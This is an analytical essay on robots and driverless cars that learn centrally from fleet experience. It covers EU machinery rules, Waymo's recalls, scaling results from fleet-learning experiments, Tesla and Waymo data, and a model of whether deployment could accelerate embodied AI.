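The EU has written rules for machines that learn, but they don't apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, a date that the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms in a document written after the latest amendment. It has extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

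- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must allow recording of their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.
- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

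Other rules apply whether or not the machine learns. Learning must not change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard either, which matters for robots that run their policy in the cloud. The machine must identify its installed safety software and collect evidence of any change to it. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover the five years after each upload.

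The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a robot that acts locally and learns centrally. The robot's own computer never learns, and its policy changes only when the manufacturer supplies a new version. But the robot and the cluster together do learn from the robot's experience, and the change in behaviour is intentional. A cautious manufacturer would assume that the extra requirements apply.

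Retraining also doesn't fit easily within the regulation's definition of a "substantial modification", which covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create or increase a danger, and that require new guards or other specified protection. Manufacturers plan their routine checkpoints, so most would fall outside the definition. The original risk assessment therefore matters more, and it has to cover policies that don't exist yet.

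The rules are strictest where learning performs a safety function. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, self-evolving safety components that use machine learning must undergo outside assessment. A learned policy that folds towels behind a conventional force limiter may avoid that requirement, but a learned system that decides when to stop for a person may not. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as the statistical one, to keep the safety layer separate.

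The regulation might not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws, and it is unclear from the text whether a humanoid counts as one. It also excludes most motor vehicles and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

In July 2026, the EU changed its AI Act so that most of the requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027, manufacturers may therefore have to meet the rules on self-evolving machines for up to 18 months before the more detailed rules on high-risk AI apply.

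Cars have a system of more specific rules on updates, and robots have no equivalent. UN Regulation No. 156 has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing updates and a way to identify the software in each vehicle. Before a release, they must check whether the update affects anything the authorities approved, and obtain further approval if it does. A companion rule, No. 155, covers cybersecurity.

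In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify their own products and don't need federal approval for each update. Federal law addresses faults mainly through recalls, after they appear. A software recall can be largely a formal record of a fix already installed. Waymo, for example, decided on its school-bus recall on 2 December 2025, two weeks after the last car had received the fix.

The formal record still matters because the regulator can check whether the fix worked. The Robot Report describes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, saying that five incidents occurred after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports a higher figure, 19, after the update. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened a formal query into the recall, which covers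 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete.

The software wasn't responsible for every incident. Wilson reports that in at least one case a remote operator misidentified a school bus. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, and argues that recall procedures should better reflect software that improves continuously. It has a point about recall notices, which are of little use when every car already has the new version. But the incidents after the fix are a strong reason to keep checking, as part of a recall, whether the fix works.

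### One place to fail, and one place to intervene

Whoever can publish a checkpoint can change how every robot in the fleet behaves. The change could come from an honest mistake, a dishonest employee, a thief with the signing key or a government that orders the company to cooperate. If the company went out of business, its robots would stop getting fixes. If the cluster also runs inference, an outage stops the whole fleet at once.

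The same concentration lets a company act quickly, without waiting for owners to visit a garage. When an unoccupied Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company changed its fleet's operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. The Jeep's manufacturer stopped the power losses with a change on its own servers while still developing a permanent repair.

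A fleet can keep that ability without letting every change spread at the same speed. Commands that only restrict a robot, such as slowing it down, closing off a task or returning it to an approved version, could take effect immediately. New behaviour could require approval from two separate teams, and each robot could choose its own random delay of up to ten days before installing it. About a tenth of the fleet would then have a bad checkpoint after one day, even if an attacker controlled the release system. The company would have to test the restricting commands too, because a sudden restriction can be dangerous, for example if a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil.

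Central release also lets a regulator restrict a whole fleet with one order to one company. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after, by the state's account, three had driven into closed construction areas on separate occasions. A regulator could also ask for the test results behind a release, or have an outside laboratory test a checkpoint before customers receive it, which would be impossible if a million robots each learned separately.

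But inspectors who relied only on the company's records would miss a lot. Media reports prompted NHTSA's first school-bus investigation, according to the agency's *Investigation PE25013* (2025), and the Austin school district supplied evidence from its own buses. Home robots have no similar institution monitoring them, so an owner would need an easy way to report harm, and the exact version the robot was running at the time, to someone other than the manufacturer.

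## What larger fleets have gained so far

Many fleet experiments show that robots improve with practice, but not that adding robots speeds up the improvement. Wang and colleagues, for example, report the gains from one fleet of 16 robots. Measuring the effect of fleet size requires repeating the training with different numbers of robots. *SOP* and *Learning from Fleet Experience* both report such comparisons.

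Failure rates make their results easier to compare than success rates. A rise in success from 95% to 98.3% looks small, but it removes two-thirds of the failures. A common way to summarise such results is to fit the curve

failure rate = *c* × *N*^(−*a*)

where *N* is the number of robots and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much fleet size matters. If *a* = 1, doubling the fleet halves the failures. If *a* = 0.5, halving them takes four times as many robots. With results from two fleet sizes, *a* is the logarithm of the ratio of failure rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio of fleet sizes.

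### From one robot to four

*SOP* trained a policy to restock groceries with one, two and four robots, for three hours each time, while people corrected the robots' mistakes.

| Robots | Failure rate after three hours | Time to reach 80% success | Robot time used to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 173.6 minutes | 174 robot-minutes |
| 2 | 11.3% | 126.5 minutes | 253 robot-minutes |
| 4 | 7.5% | 71.7 minutes | 287 robot-minutes |

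*SOP* describes the speed-up as near-linear, which is generous. Four robots reached 80% success 2.4 times as fast as one, taking 72 minutes when linear scaling would have taken 43. They also used 65% more total robot time than the single robot.

The choice of 80% as the target matters a lot. The single robot finished at 80.5%, so it would not have reached a target of 85% within the three hours. A lower target might have given quite a different speed-up.

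The failure rates give *a* ≈ 0.7. The first doubling of the fleet gives 0.8 and the second 0.6, which could be an early sign of diminishing returns or just noise. If each failure rate comes from 200 attempts, as in the project's main grocery test, chance variation in the tests alone would allow any value of *a* from about 0.3 to 1.1.

It is also unclear whether the extra robots helped in any way other than by supplying more data. After 45 minutes, four robots had together worked as long as one robot does in three hours, but they had not yet reached 80%, which the single robot had reached by the three-hour mark. By this measure, an hour of experience from four robots taught the policy no more than an hour from one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the four robots, because the same four GPUs had only 45 minutes to train on their recordings and three hours to train on the single robot's.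 *SOP* suggests that variety did help, by keeping the policy from adapting too closely to one workstation.

### From a handful of robots to 96

*Learning from Fleet Experience* covers a much wider range. It tested FERT, the method that copies the fleet's own successes, on five tasks. Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size. The table shows failure rates in 120 attempts on the held-out robots.

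| Task | Before FERT | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | 32 robots | 64 robots | 96 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 1.7% | – | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | – | – | – |
| Folding clothes | 14.2% | – | 16.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% | – | – | – |
| Charging a phone | 40.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 18.3% | – | – | 25.0% | 7.5% | 6.7% | – | – |
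| Packing a phone | 20.8% | – | 49.2% | 29.2% | 13.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 1.7% |

On every task, the smallest fleet, with four robots, ended with a worse policy than it started with. The difference for flowers and clothes is small enough to be due to chance, but failures in phone packing more than doubled. With eight robots, the policy still got worse at packing phones and assembling stools.

The team suggests that a small fleet collects too few successes to provide good matches for its failures, and the settings make that plausible. With four robots, the pool of successes holds about 100 phone-packing episodes, so FERT's ten best matches for each failure make up a tenth of the pool. With 96 robots, the pool can hold about 2,400, and the matches are likely to be much closer. A company with five robots might therefore get a worse policy instead of a smaller version of the 96-robot result.

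Phone packing provides the best evidence that fleet size matters. Success rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96, which gives *a* ≈ 1.2. A fit to all six fleet sizes gives about 1.0. If doubling the fleet exactly halved the failures, the six tests would have had about 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 3 failures. The actual counts were close, at 59, 35, 16, 9, 6 and 2.

The value of 1.2 is much less certain than the fit to all six points because it depends heavily on the two failures in the 96-robot test. One more failure would have lowered it to 0.9, and one fewer would have raised it to 1.5. Without the 96-robot result, the change from 16 to 64 robots gives 0.7, the same as in *SOP*. Given the luck involved in testing, the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.0. The two projects therefore don't disagree about it, since neither measured it precisely enough to show a difference.

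Gains on the other tasks are less regular, and no single exponent describes both stool assembly and phone charging. Doubling the fleet from 16 to 32 robots removed only one failure in 120 from stool assembly, while going from two robots to four cut phone-charging failures to a sixth.

### Corrections that did not scale

The same project also varied the fleet for HG-DAgger, in which people take over to correct the robots. The starting policy had been trained only on demonstrations.

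| Task | Demonstrations only | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 36% | 86% | 91% | 98% | – |
| Folding clothes | 65% | 77% | 81% | 86% | – |
| Charging a phone | 16% | 1% | 59% | 59% | – |
| Assembling a stool | 63% | 2% | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Packing a phone | 2% | 2% | 33% | 65% | 68% |

The figures are success rates. The single-robot results for charging and stool assembly are surprising. A policy that had assembled stools in 63% of attempts managed only 2% after training on corrections from one robot. The tests used different robots from the one used in training, so the policy may have learned that robot's quirks, or one operator's habits, and may still have worked well on the original robot. Using four robots was enough to fix the problem. For a company whose policy has to run on many machines, this is probably a better reason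 to use a fleet than speed is.

Gains on the three harder tasks mostly stopped beyond four or eight robots, and stool assembly got worse with 16. That drop is too large to attribute to chance in testing, though a second training run might have gone differently. The team's tentative explanation is that people could not properly watch and correct so many robots. But pooling the phone-packing data from all the HG-DAgger runs raised success from 68% for the 16-robot run alone to 79%, so the policy could still benefit from more data of this kind.

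RLT, a method that used only one robot, also did surprisingly well. It keeps the large policy fixed and uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts its movements. Starting from the same policy as FERT, the robot practised packing phones for about 40 complete episodes, with people controlling it around 40% of the time. It then succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 71% for FERT with eight robots and 87% with 16. Larger fleets did better than RLT, and FERT's best result beat RLT's on every task. Still, a few dozen closely supervised attempts on one robot can improve a policy as much as a day of unsupervised practice by a moderate fleet.

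### Why the curves can't be extended

The two headline exponents, 0.7 and 1.2, give forecasts that differ a hundredfold for a fleet of a million robots. If the 96-robot policy's failure rate of 1.7% kept falling along the curve with *a* = 0.7, the policy would fail about once in 39,000 attempts at that fleet size. With *a* = 1.2, it would fail about once in four million. The data are consistent with both exponents.

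Even a precise exponent would describe only the range of fleet sizes it was measured on. *SOP* has three points spanning a fourfold range, and the phone task has six spanning a 24-fold range. A million robots would be another 10,000-fold increase. A curve that looks straight over a short range can flatten once the remaining failures have causes that practice can't fix, such as a gripper that can't hold a particular lid. Stool assembly may already have reached that point at 32 robots. *SOP* calls it an open question whether its scaling extends to much larger fleets.

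The experiments varied the amount of data as well as the number of robots. Each robot worked for the same time, so 96 robots collected roughly six times as much experience as 16. Nobody compared 96 robots working for one day with 16 working for six days, which would separate the effect of more robots from that of more data. If only the amount of data matters, a company that can wait six days could use 16 robots instead of 96.

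Variety may matter too. Detailed records from the 96-robot run show that two robots succeeded in most of their episodes and two others failed in most of theirs, although all were the same model and did the same job. A robot that rarely succeeds can supply failures for the search but few movements worth copying, so it depends on the others for those.

All of these results come from AgiBot's two-armed robots, and each project used a single model. The tasks were highly repetitive. In the clothes test, for instance, the shirts came in the same three colours as in training. People attended the robots throughout. In homes, a bigger fleet would encounter many more kinds of rooms and objects. This might make each additional robot more valuable, or spread the experience too thinly over tasks with little in common.

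### Cars as the longest test

Driverless cars have a much longer record, from two companies that made nearly opposite choices. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras and a data connection. Many owners use its Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes but requires them to watch the road. Waymo owns its cars and had about 4,000 in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

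Waymo's cars carry more sensors than Tesla's, which rely on cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that safe driving at scale needs cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and that detailed maps also help. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had shown the extra equipment to be unnecessary, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

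The companies also collect different kinds of experience. With the owner's permission, a Tesla can upload selected clips from its cameras. Some are demonstrations of a person driving, and others are corrections, in which a person takes over from the software. Waymo's clips come mostly from cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo uses an automated critic and rider feedback to find driving worth examining. Other software labels it, and Waymo then retrains its models and tests them in simulation before a safety review.

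| Late 2026 | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that can supply data | Millions of customers' cars and about 1,300 robotaxis | About 4,000 robotaxis |
| Main sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 (best week to mid-October) | 3.9 million (average for April to June) |
| Total driverless miles | Up to 10 million by December | 271 million by June |
| Driverless service | Mostly in Texas and Florida | 14 cities |

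The weekly figures come from Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla overtook Waymo in Austin, with 438,000 miles in one October week against 406,000, but this compares Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average, because Waymo publishes its mileage months later. Tesla's total of 10 million miles is also uncertain, because it may include miles with a supervisor in the car, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The count of 14 cities is from Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger, which hurts revenue but still produces driving data.

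### What Tesla's millions of cars bought

If a million of Tesla's customers each drive 200 miles a week, their cars cover about 50 times as many miles as Waymo's do without a driver. Even with the lower exponent of 0.7, a fleet with 50 times the experience would fail about 15 times less often. Tesla's fleet did not gain that advantage. Waymo has been driving without anyone at the wheel since 2020. In July 2025, data from a volunteer-run tracker showed that drivers using Tesla's latest customer software still had to take over to avoid danger, known as a critical disengagement, about every 340 miles (Fortune, 2025). Volunteers differ in how soon they take over, and most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. But a car that needs a driver to take over every few hundred miles can't operate without one, so millions of cars had not been enough to make Tesla's customer software driverless by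 then.

Tesla then improved quickly. Its robotaxis began carrying passengers in June 2025, with a monitor in each car. By August 2026, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that total in early September, and by mid-October the cars were driving more than 500,000 miles a week.

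The customer fleet may have made this faster growth possible. Kothari points out that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles. But Tesla started its service much later, with better AI models and chips than Waymo had in the 2010s, and could see what worked for a competitor.

Waymo explains the long delay by arguing that supervised miles are a poor substitute for driverless ones, because a human driver handles awkward situations before the software has to. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reads this as a direct criticism of Tesla, and Waymo benefits from making it. The evidence on robots supports the argument only in part. A takeover does end the software's attempt, so nobody learns how it would have coped. But takeovers are also corrections, the kind of data that worked so well in *SOP*. Tesla may have lacked a way to get enough value from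 them, and a larger fleet doesn't provide one.

### Safety with a smaller fleet

Waymo has much stronger evidence that its cars are safe. It reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million driverless miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads, a reduction of 82%. For serious injuries the reduction is 95%. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and outside researchers can check them. The human figure for crashes with any injury includes an uncertain adjustment for unreported crashes.

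Tesla's record is too short for a similar comparison. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by February 2026, several times the rate in two benchmarks for human drivers. This comparison probably makes Tesla look worse than it was, because robotaxi companies have to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't. In July, Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. If "notable" means a crash with an injury, a driver as safe as Waymo's human benchmark would have about a 24% chance of driving that far without one, so the announcement is weak evidence of how safe Tesla's cars are.

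Waymo's results by city also say something about sharing experience.

| City or area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 million | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82 million | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21 million | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 9 million | 0.81 | 87% |

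Cars in Austin and Atlanta compare better with local human drivers than cars in Phoenix do, despite having driven a fraction of the miles. This fits the idea that cars in a new city benefit from what the fleet learned elsewhere. If they learned only from local experience, Austin and Atlanta should have the worst records. The comparison isn't proof, since the Phoenix figure includes years of older software and the Atlanta figure rests on only about seven crashes.

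### What the car comparison can't isolate

Waymo's success shows that a company can run a large driverless service without millions of data-gathering cars, though fleet size may still matter. Besides its sensors and maps, Waymo had a long head start, and it examines tens of billions of simulated miles alongside its real ones. It also runs a separate safety system in each car that can reject the main system's plans. Any of these could have outweighed Tesla's advantage in numbers. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in an interview that better AI alone is not enough to deploy driverless cars safely at scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

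The amount of driverless service is also an imperfect measure of software quality, because it depends on where regulators allow the cars, how many cars a company can afford and how much risk it accepts. Tesla's robotaxis are mostly in two states with relatively few restrictions. A company could test the value of fleet data much more directly by training one model on recordings from a tenth of its cars and another on recordings from all of them, and comparing the two in the same simulated tests.

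Waymo's expansion will provide a rougher test. The company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October 2026. If its crash rate followed the robot curves, it would fall to between a third and a seventh of today's level. That seems unlikely for injury crashes, because about half of those that remain are front-to-rear collisions, and a Waymo car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. It would be better to count only the crashes that the software could have prevented, but someone would have to judge which ones those were.

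### Gains from robots at work

Companies have published much less about commercial robot fleets, and the most detailed figures come from their own experiments. In *SOP*, practice typically doubled the number of attempts a robot completed in an hour, and the improved policies then folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the final policies beat six human operators on all five tasks, by an average of 17 percentage points. The operators were steering the robots remotely, so this doesn't mean the robots outperformed people using their own hands.

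Nomagic, which supplies warehouse robots, is closer to the commercial case. In *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Wulfmeier, argues that the last stretch to 99.9% reliability and beyond comes from deployed robots rather than pretraining. He reports that a Nomagic VLA handles difficult items for a paying customer, with conventional software as a backup when it fails. He doesn't give success rates before and after learning from that work, or say how the result depends on fleet size.

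A useful report would show how failures and human interventions per thousand items changed as the fleet grew, for the same kind of work. It would also separate the effects of the learned policy from those of the conventional software around it, because improving either could make the system more reliable.

The robot experiments are little help in estimating how large a fleet that level of reliability would need. Raising the phone-packing policy's success rate from 98.3% to 99.9% means cutting failures about 17-fold. For a day of similar length, that would take about 1,000 robots if *a* = 1.2 and more than 5,000 if *a* = 0.7.

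## Whether the loop would speed up embodied AI as a whole

A company that needs thousands of robots to reach 99.9% reliability must first find paying work for them, but most customers want reliable robots before they pay. A fleet that learns could solve this problem gradually. Robots that are good enough for a few jobs collect experience, which makes them good enough for more jobs, and the income from those jobs pays for more robots. If each round of this loop were bigger than the last, it could speed up embodied AI as a whole.

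### A simple model

Let *N* be the number of robots and *E* their stock of useful experience, measured in robot-years. Each year:

1. The robots add *s* × *N* to the stock, where *s* is the share of their experience that teaches the policy something new.
2. The failure rate falls to *c* × *E*^(−*a*), where *c* is a constant.
3. The number of jobs worth giving to robots rises in proportion to (1/failure rate)^*b*.
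4. Manufacturers build robots for those jobs, closing a fraction 1/τ of the gap between jobs and robots each year.

The fleet experiments gave values of about 0.7 and 1.2 for *a*, with wide margins of error. They did not measure *b*. The runs below assume that *b* = 1, so halving the failure rate doubles the number of jobs.

Suppose 10,000 robots start with 10,000 robot-years of useful experience, a failure rate of 5% and just enough jobs to keep them busy. In the baseline run, *a* is 1.2, all experience is new, and manufacturers fill every job within a year. After one year experience has doubled, which cuts the failure rate to 2.2% and raises the number of jobs and robots to 23,000. Those robots add 23,000 robot-years in the second year, and so on. Each of the other runs changes one assumption.

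| Run | Fleet growth in year 1 | Fleet growth in year 5 | Fleet after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 130% | 262% | 1.8 million |
| Lower exponent, *a* = 0.7 | 62% | 33% | 65,000 |
| Only a tenth of experience is new | 12% | 13% | 18,000 |
| The new share halves whenever the stock doubles | 130% | 30% | 106,000 |
| Slower building, τ = 3 years | 43% | 100% | 167,000 |

If manufacturers keep up with demand, *N* is proportional to *E*^(*ab*). Experience then grows each year by a fraction *sN*/*E*, which is proportional to *E*^(*ab* − 1). That fraction rises over time if *ab* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, so small differences in *a* or *b* can decide the outcome. For example, growth would slow if *a* were 1.2 and *b* were 0.8, because *ab* would be 0.96, but it would accelerate if *a* were 0.7 and *b* were 1.5, because *ab* would be 1.05.

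A low but constant share of new experience only delays the loop. If a tenth of the experience is new, the fleet needs more than 30 years to reach the size that the baseline fleet reaches in five. A share that keeps falling is a bigger obstacle. If it halves each time the stock doubles, growth accelerates only if *a* × *b* exceeds 2. Slow building also delays growth without stopping it.

The model leaves out two things that would stop growth altogether: failures that practice can't fix, and running out of jobs.

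### How much deployment teaches

In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) argues that most deployment data has limited value. He points out that useful work usually requires success rates of 97% to 99.9% or higher, and that the easiest way to reach them is to narrow the task. A factory can give the robot the same part in the same position all day, but then the robot rarely meets anything new, so what it learns doesn't help much with the next task.

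Paxton illustrates how much the robot misses by counting possible situations. Describing the position of a two-armed mobile robot takes 18 numbers, and each nearby object adds six more. If each number could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁴ situations with one object and 10⁴⁸ with five. The count exaggerates the problem, because most of those situations never matter and a policy can apply what it learns in one to others like it. Still, a robot that inserts the same plug all day sees very few of the situations that a general-purpose robot would need to handle. For a job that narrow, a company can collect enough data before deployment and doesn't need the loop.

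Homes supply more variety, since every kitchen is different. Paxton cites Weave Robotics and 1X, where a person can take control remotely when a home robot gets stuck. Each rescue records a situation the robot couldn't handle and how the person handled it. He expects this to work but calls it an "excruciating" way to collect data.

A supporter of deployment could reply that it exposes rare failures nobody would think to stage. Suppose a carton tears in an unusual way once in 100,000 attempts. A robot making 100 attempts a day would encounter this about once every three years, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would encounter it ten times a day. Paxton objects that useful failures become harder to find as a policy improves, and that seeing one failure doesn't reveal all the ways it can happen. Those are serious problems for a small fleet, but a fleet that records 300 examples in a month has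 a much better chance of learning from them.

But training on rare failures mostly makes robots better at jobs they already do. It could help raise a carton-handling policy's success rate from 98% to 99.9%, but not teach it a new job such as cooking. In the model, *b* would then fall towards zero once every warehouse that wanted such a robot had one. To expand into new kinds of work, the loop needs robots in varied places such as homes, but a home robot has to be fairly capable before many people will buy one.

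The model also assumes that all robots share their experience. China alone had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers in 2025, according to its industry ministry (Fortune, 2026). If 100 equally large companies kept their data to themselves, each would have 1% of the total and, with *a* = 0.7, a failure rate 25 times as high as with a common pool. The real market is much more concentrated. A company with 43% of the robots, AgiBot's share of shipments in early 2026, would have a failure rate only 1.8 times as high. But this assumes that AgiBot receives recordings from every robot it sells, and many buyers may keep theirs.

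### When better robots find more work

Because robots need very high success rates, *b* probably isn't constant. Raising a robot's success rate from 80% to 90% may open up almost no jobs, while raising it from 96% to 99% may open up many. The loop could therefore appear not to work for years and then start quickly. Until then, someone other than the customer has to pay for the robots.

Paxton uses a task from Xiaomi to show how slow the final gains in reliability can be. A robot that inserts self-tapping nuts started with a success rate of 90.2% and took about four months to reach 98%. Its failure rate fell about fivefold in that time, which seems fast compared with building a factory. But this is only one task, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from experience on the job.

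Robot sales so far are weak evidence about *b*, because most buyers want something other than routine labour. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data production and research. Another 19% were for service and guidance, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. The last two shares amount to about 4,000 robots in six months.

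The share of robots going to factories is rising. AgiBot's robots now test tablets on a production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The company has also placed more than 300 robots in a theme park and 100 in ASDA shops as guides. These crowded places can supply varied recordings, but a robot that dances or gives directions learns little about using its hands.

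Some buyers are paying for experience directly. CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) cites the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, as saying that institutions and companies bought most of those robots to help develop and improve AI models. This reverses the order of the loop, since developers are buying robots before there are jobs for them. This can start the loop, but it depends on investors and governments staying patient.

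### How many robots there are

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists figures of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese manufacturers. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. For AgiBot alone, IDC counted about 8,600 humanoids and Counterpoint counted 9,700.

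The figures for 2025 also disagree. IDC (2026) reports more than 18,000 shipments, whereas *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IFR counted about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use. Differences in which robots and buyers were included probably explain much of the gap.

All the counts for 2026 show fast growth. Counterpoint counted over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), and expects more than 50,000 for the year, about three times as many as in 2025. IDC raised its forecast for 2030 from 510,000 shipments in April to more than 750,000 by October. Growing from 50,000 in 2026 to 750,000 in 2030 would mean roughly doubling every year. Even the higher forecast therefore implies that growth will slow, whereas it speeds up in the model's accelerating runs.

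Humanoids are still a small share of robots. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that carry goods, were almost 250,000. Most of these machines do repetitive work, and many don't run a learned policy, so they can't simply join a fleet that learns centrally.

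The amount of robot time is unlikely to limit the loop; what the robots do in that time matters far more. If the 38,000 humanoids each worked eight hours a day, they would record about 111 million hours a year. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year to train π0, according to Paxton's earlier essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* Even if only 1% of the humanoids' time were useful, that would be more than 100 times as much.

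### Progress that doesn't need a fleet

Other sources of training data would add to *E* regardless of how many robots were at work. If those sources are large enough, robots will improve quickly even if the loop is weak, and the fleet will mainly benefit from progress made elsewhere.

In the same essay, Paxton estimates how long a robot would take to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount of text used to train the language model Llama 2. He assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second, far fewer than it records, because neighbouring images are so similar. One robot working without a break would need over 6,000 years. After allowing for downtime and unhelpful data, he raises the estimate to 70,000 robot-years.

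A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. He then assumes that simulation and video of people each make collection ten times faster:

70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

This is probably too optimistic. Adding ten years of simulation and ten years of video to every robot-year gives 21 years of data, so if a year of each is worth the same, the fleet would need 3.3 years. Dividing by ten twice works only if the two sources multiply each other's value, and Paxton acknowledges that they may not combine this way. But even 3.3 years is short, and 38,000 robots could supply 70,000 robot-years in under two years without simulation or video, if their work were varied enough.

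Simulation can produce practice much faster than real robots can. Paxton cites an NVIDIA project that turned 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones, though he doubts this ratio would hold indefinitely. Realism is still difficult to achieve, especially with friction and cloth.

**Video of people** shows many kinds of tasks, but it doesn't record the forces or joint movements a robot needs. Michael, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in August 2026, notes that laboratories generally still combine it with demonstrations on real robots. Figure trained a navigation skill from human video alone, but it used teleoperation and simulation to train the systems that moved the robot's body.

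**World models** predict what will happen next, for example what the robot's cameras will see if it pushes a cup. A policy can use those predictions to choose the robot's movements, or practise in simulations built from them. Counterpoint Research says that combining world models with VLAs makes robots more robust and helps them handle tasks with few or no examples, but it gives no test results. A world model may wrongly predict how a material behaves if the material wasn't in its training recordings, so recordings from a varied fleet could improve it.

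### General AI models that control robots

The remaining alternative is that general-purpose AI improves robots without much new robot data. Michael describes two ways this could happen. A frontier model could control a robot itself, probably by giving instructions to a smaller, faster policy. Or it could help researchers build better simulators, extract movements from existing video, or invent better training methods. In either case, robots could improve much faster than a curve fitted to fleet size would predict.

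When Michael wrote this, the evidence for direct control was weak. In July, Anthropic researchers had tested several frontier models on simulated kitchen tasks with a robot arm (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*). When the models chose each movement themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. They did much better when supervising a VLA, but the combination was still worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA couldn't do, where the best models helped.

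OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than three weeks after the Foundation published Michael's article. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Astra improved the painting over several attempts, without a robot policy trained for the job.

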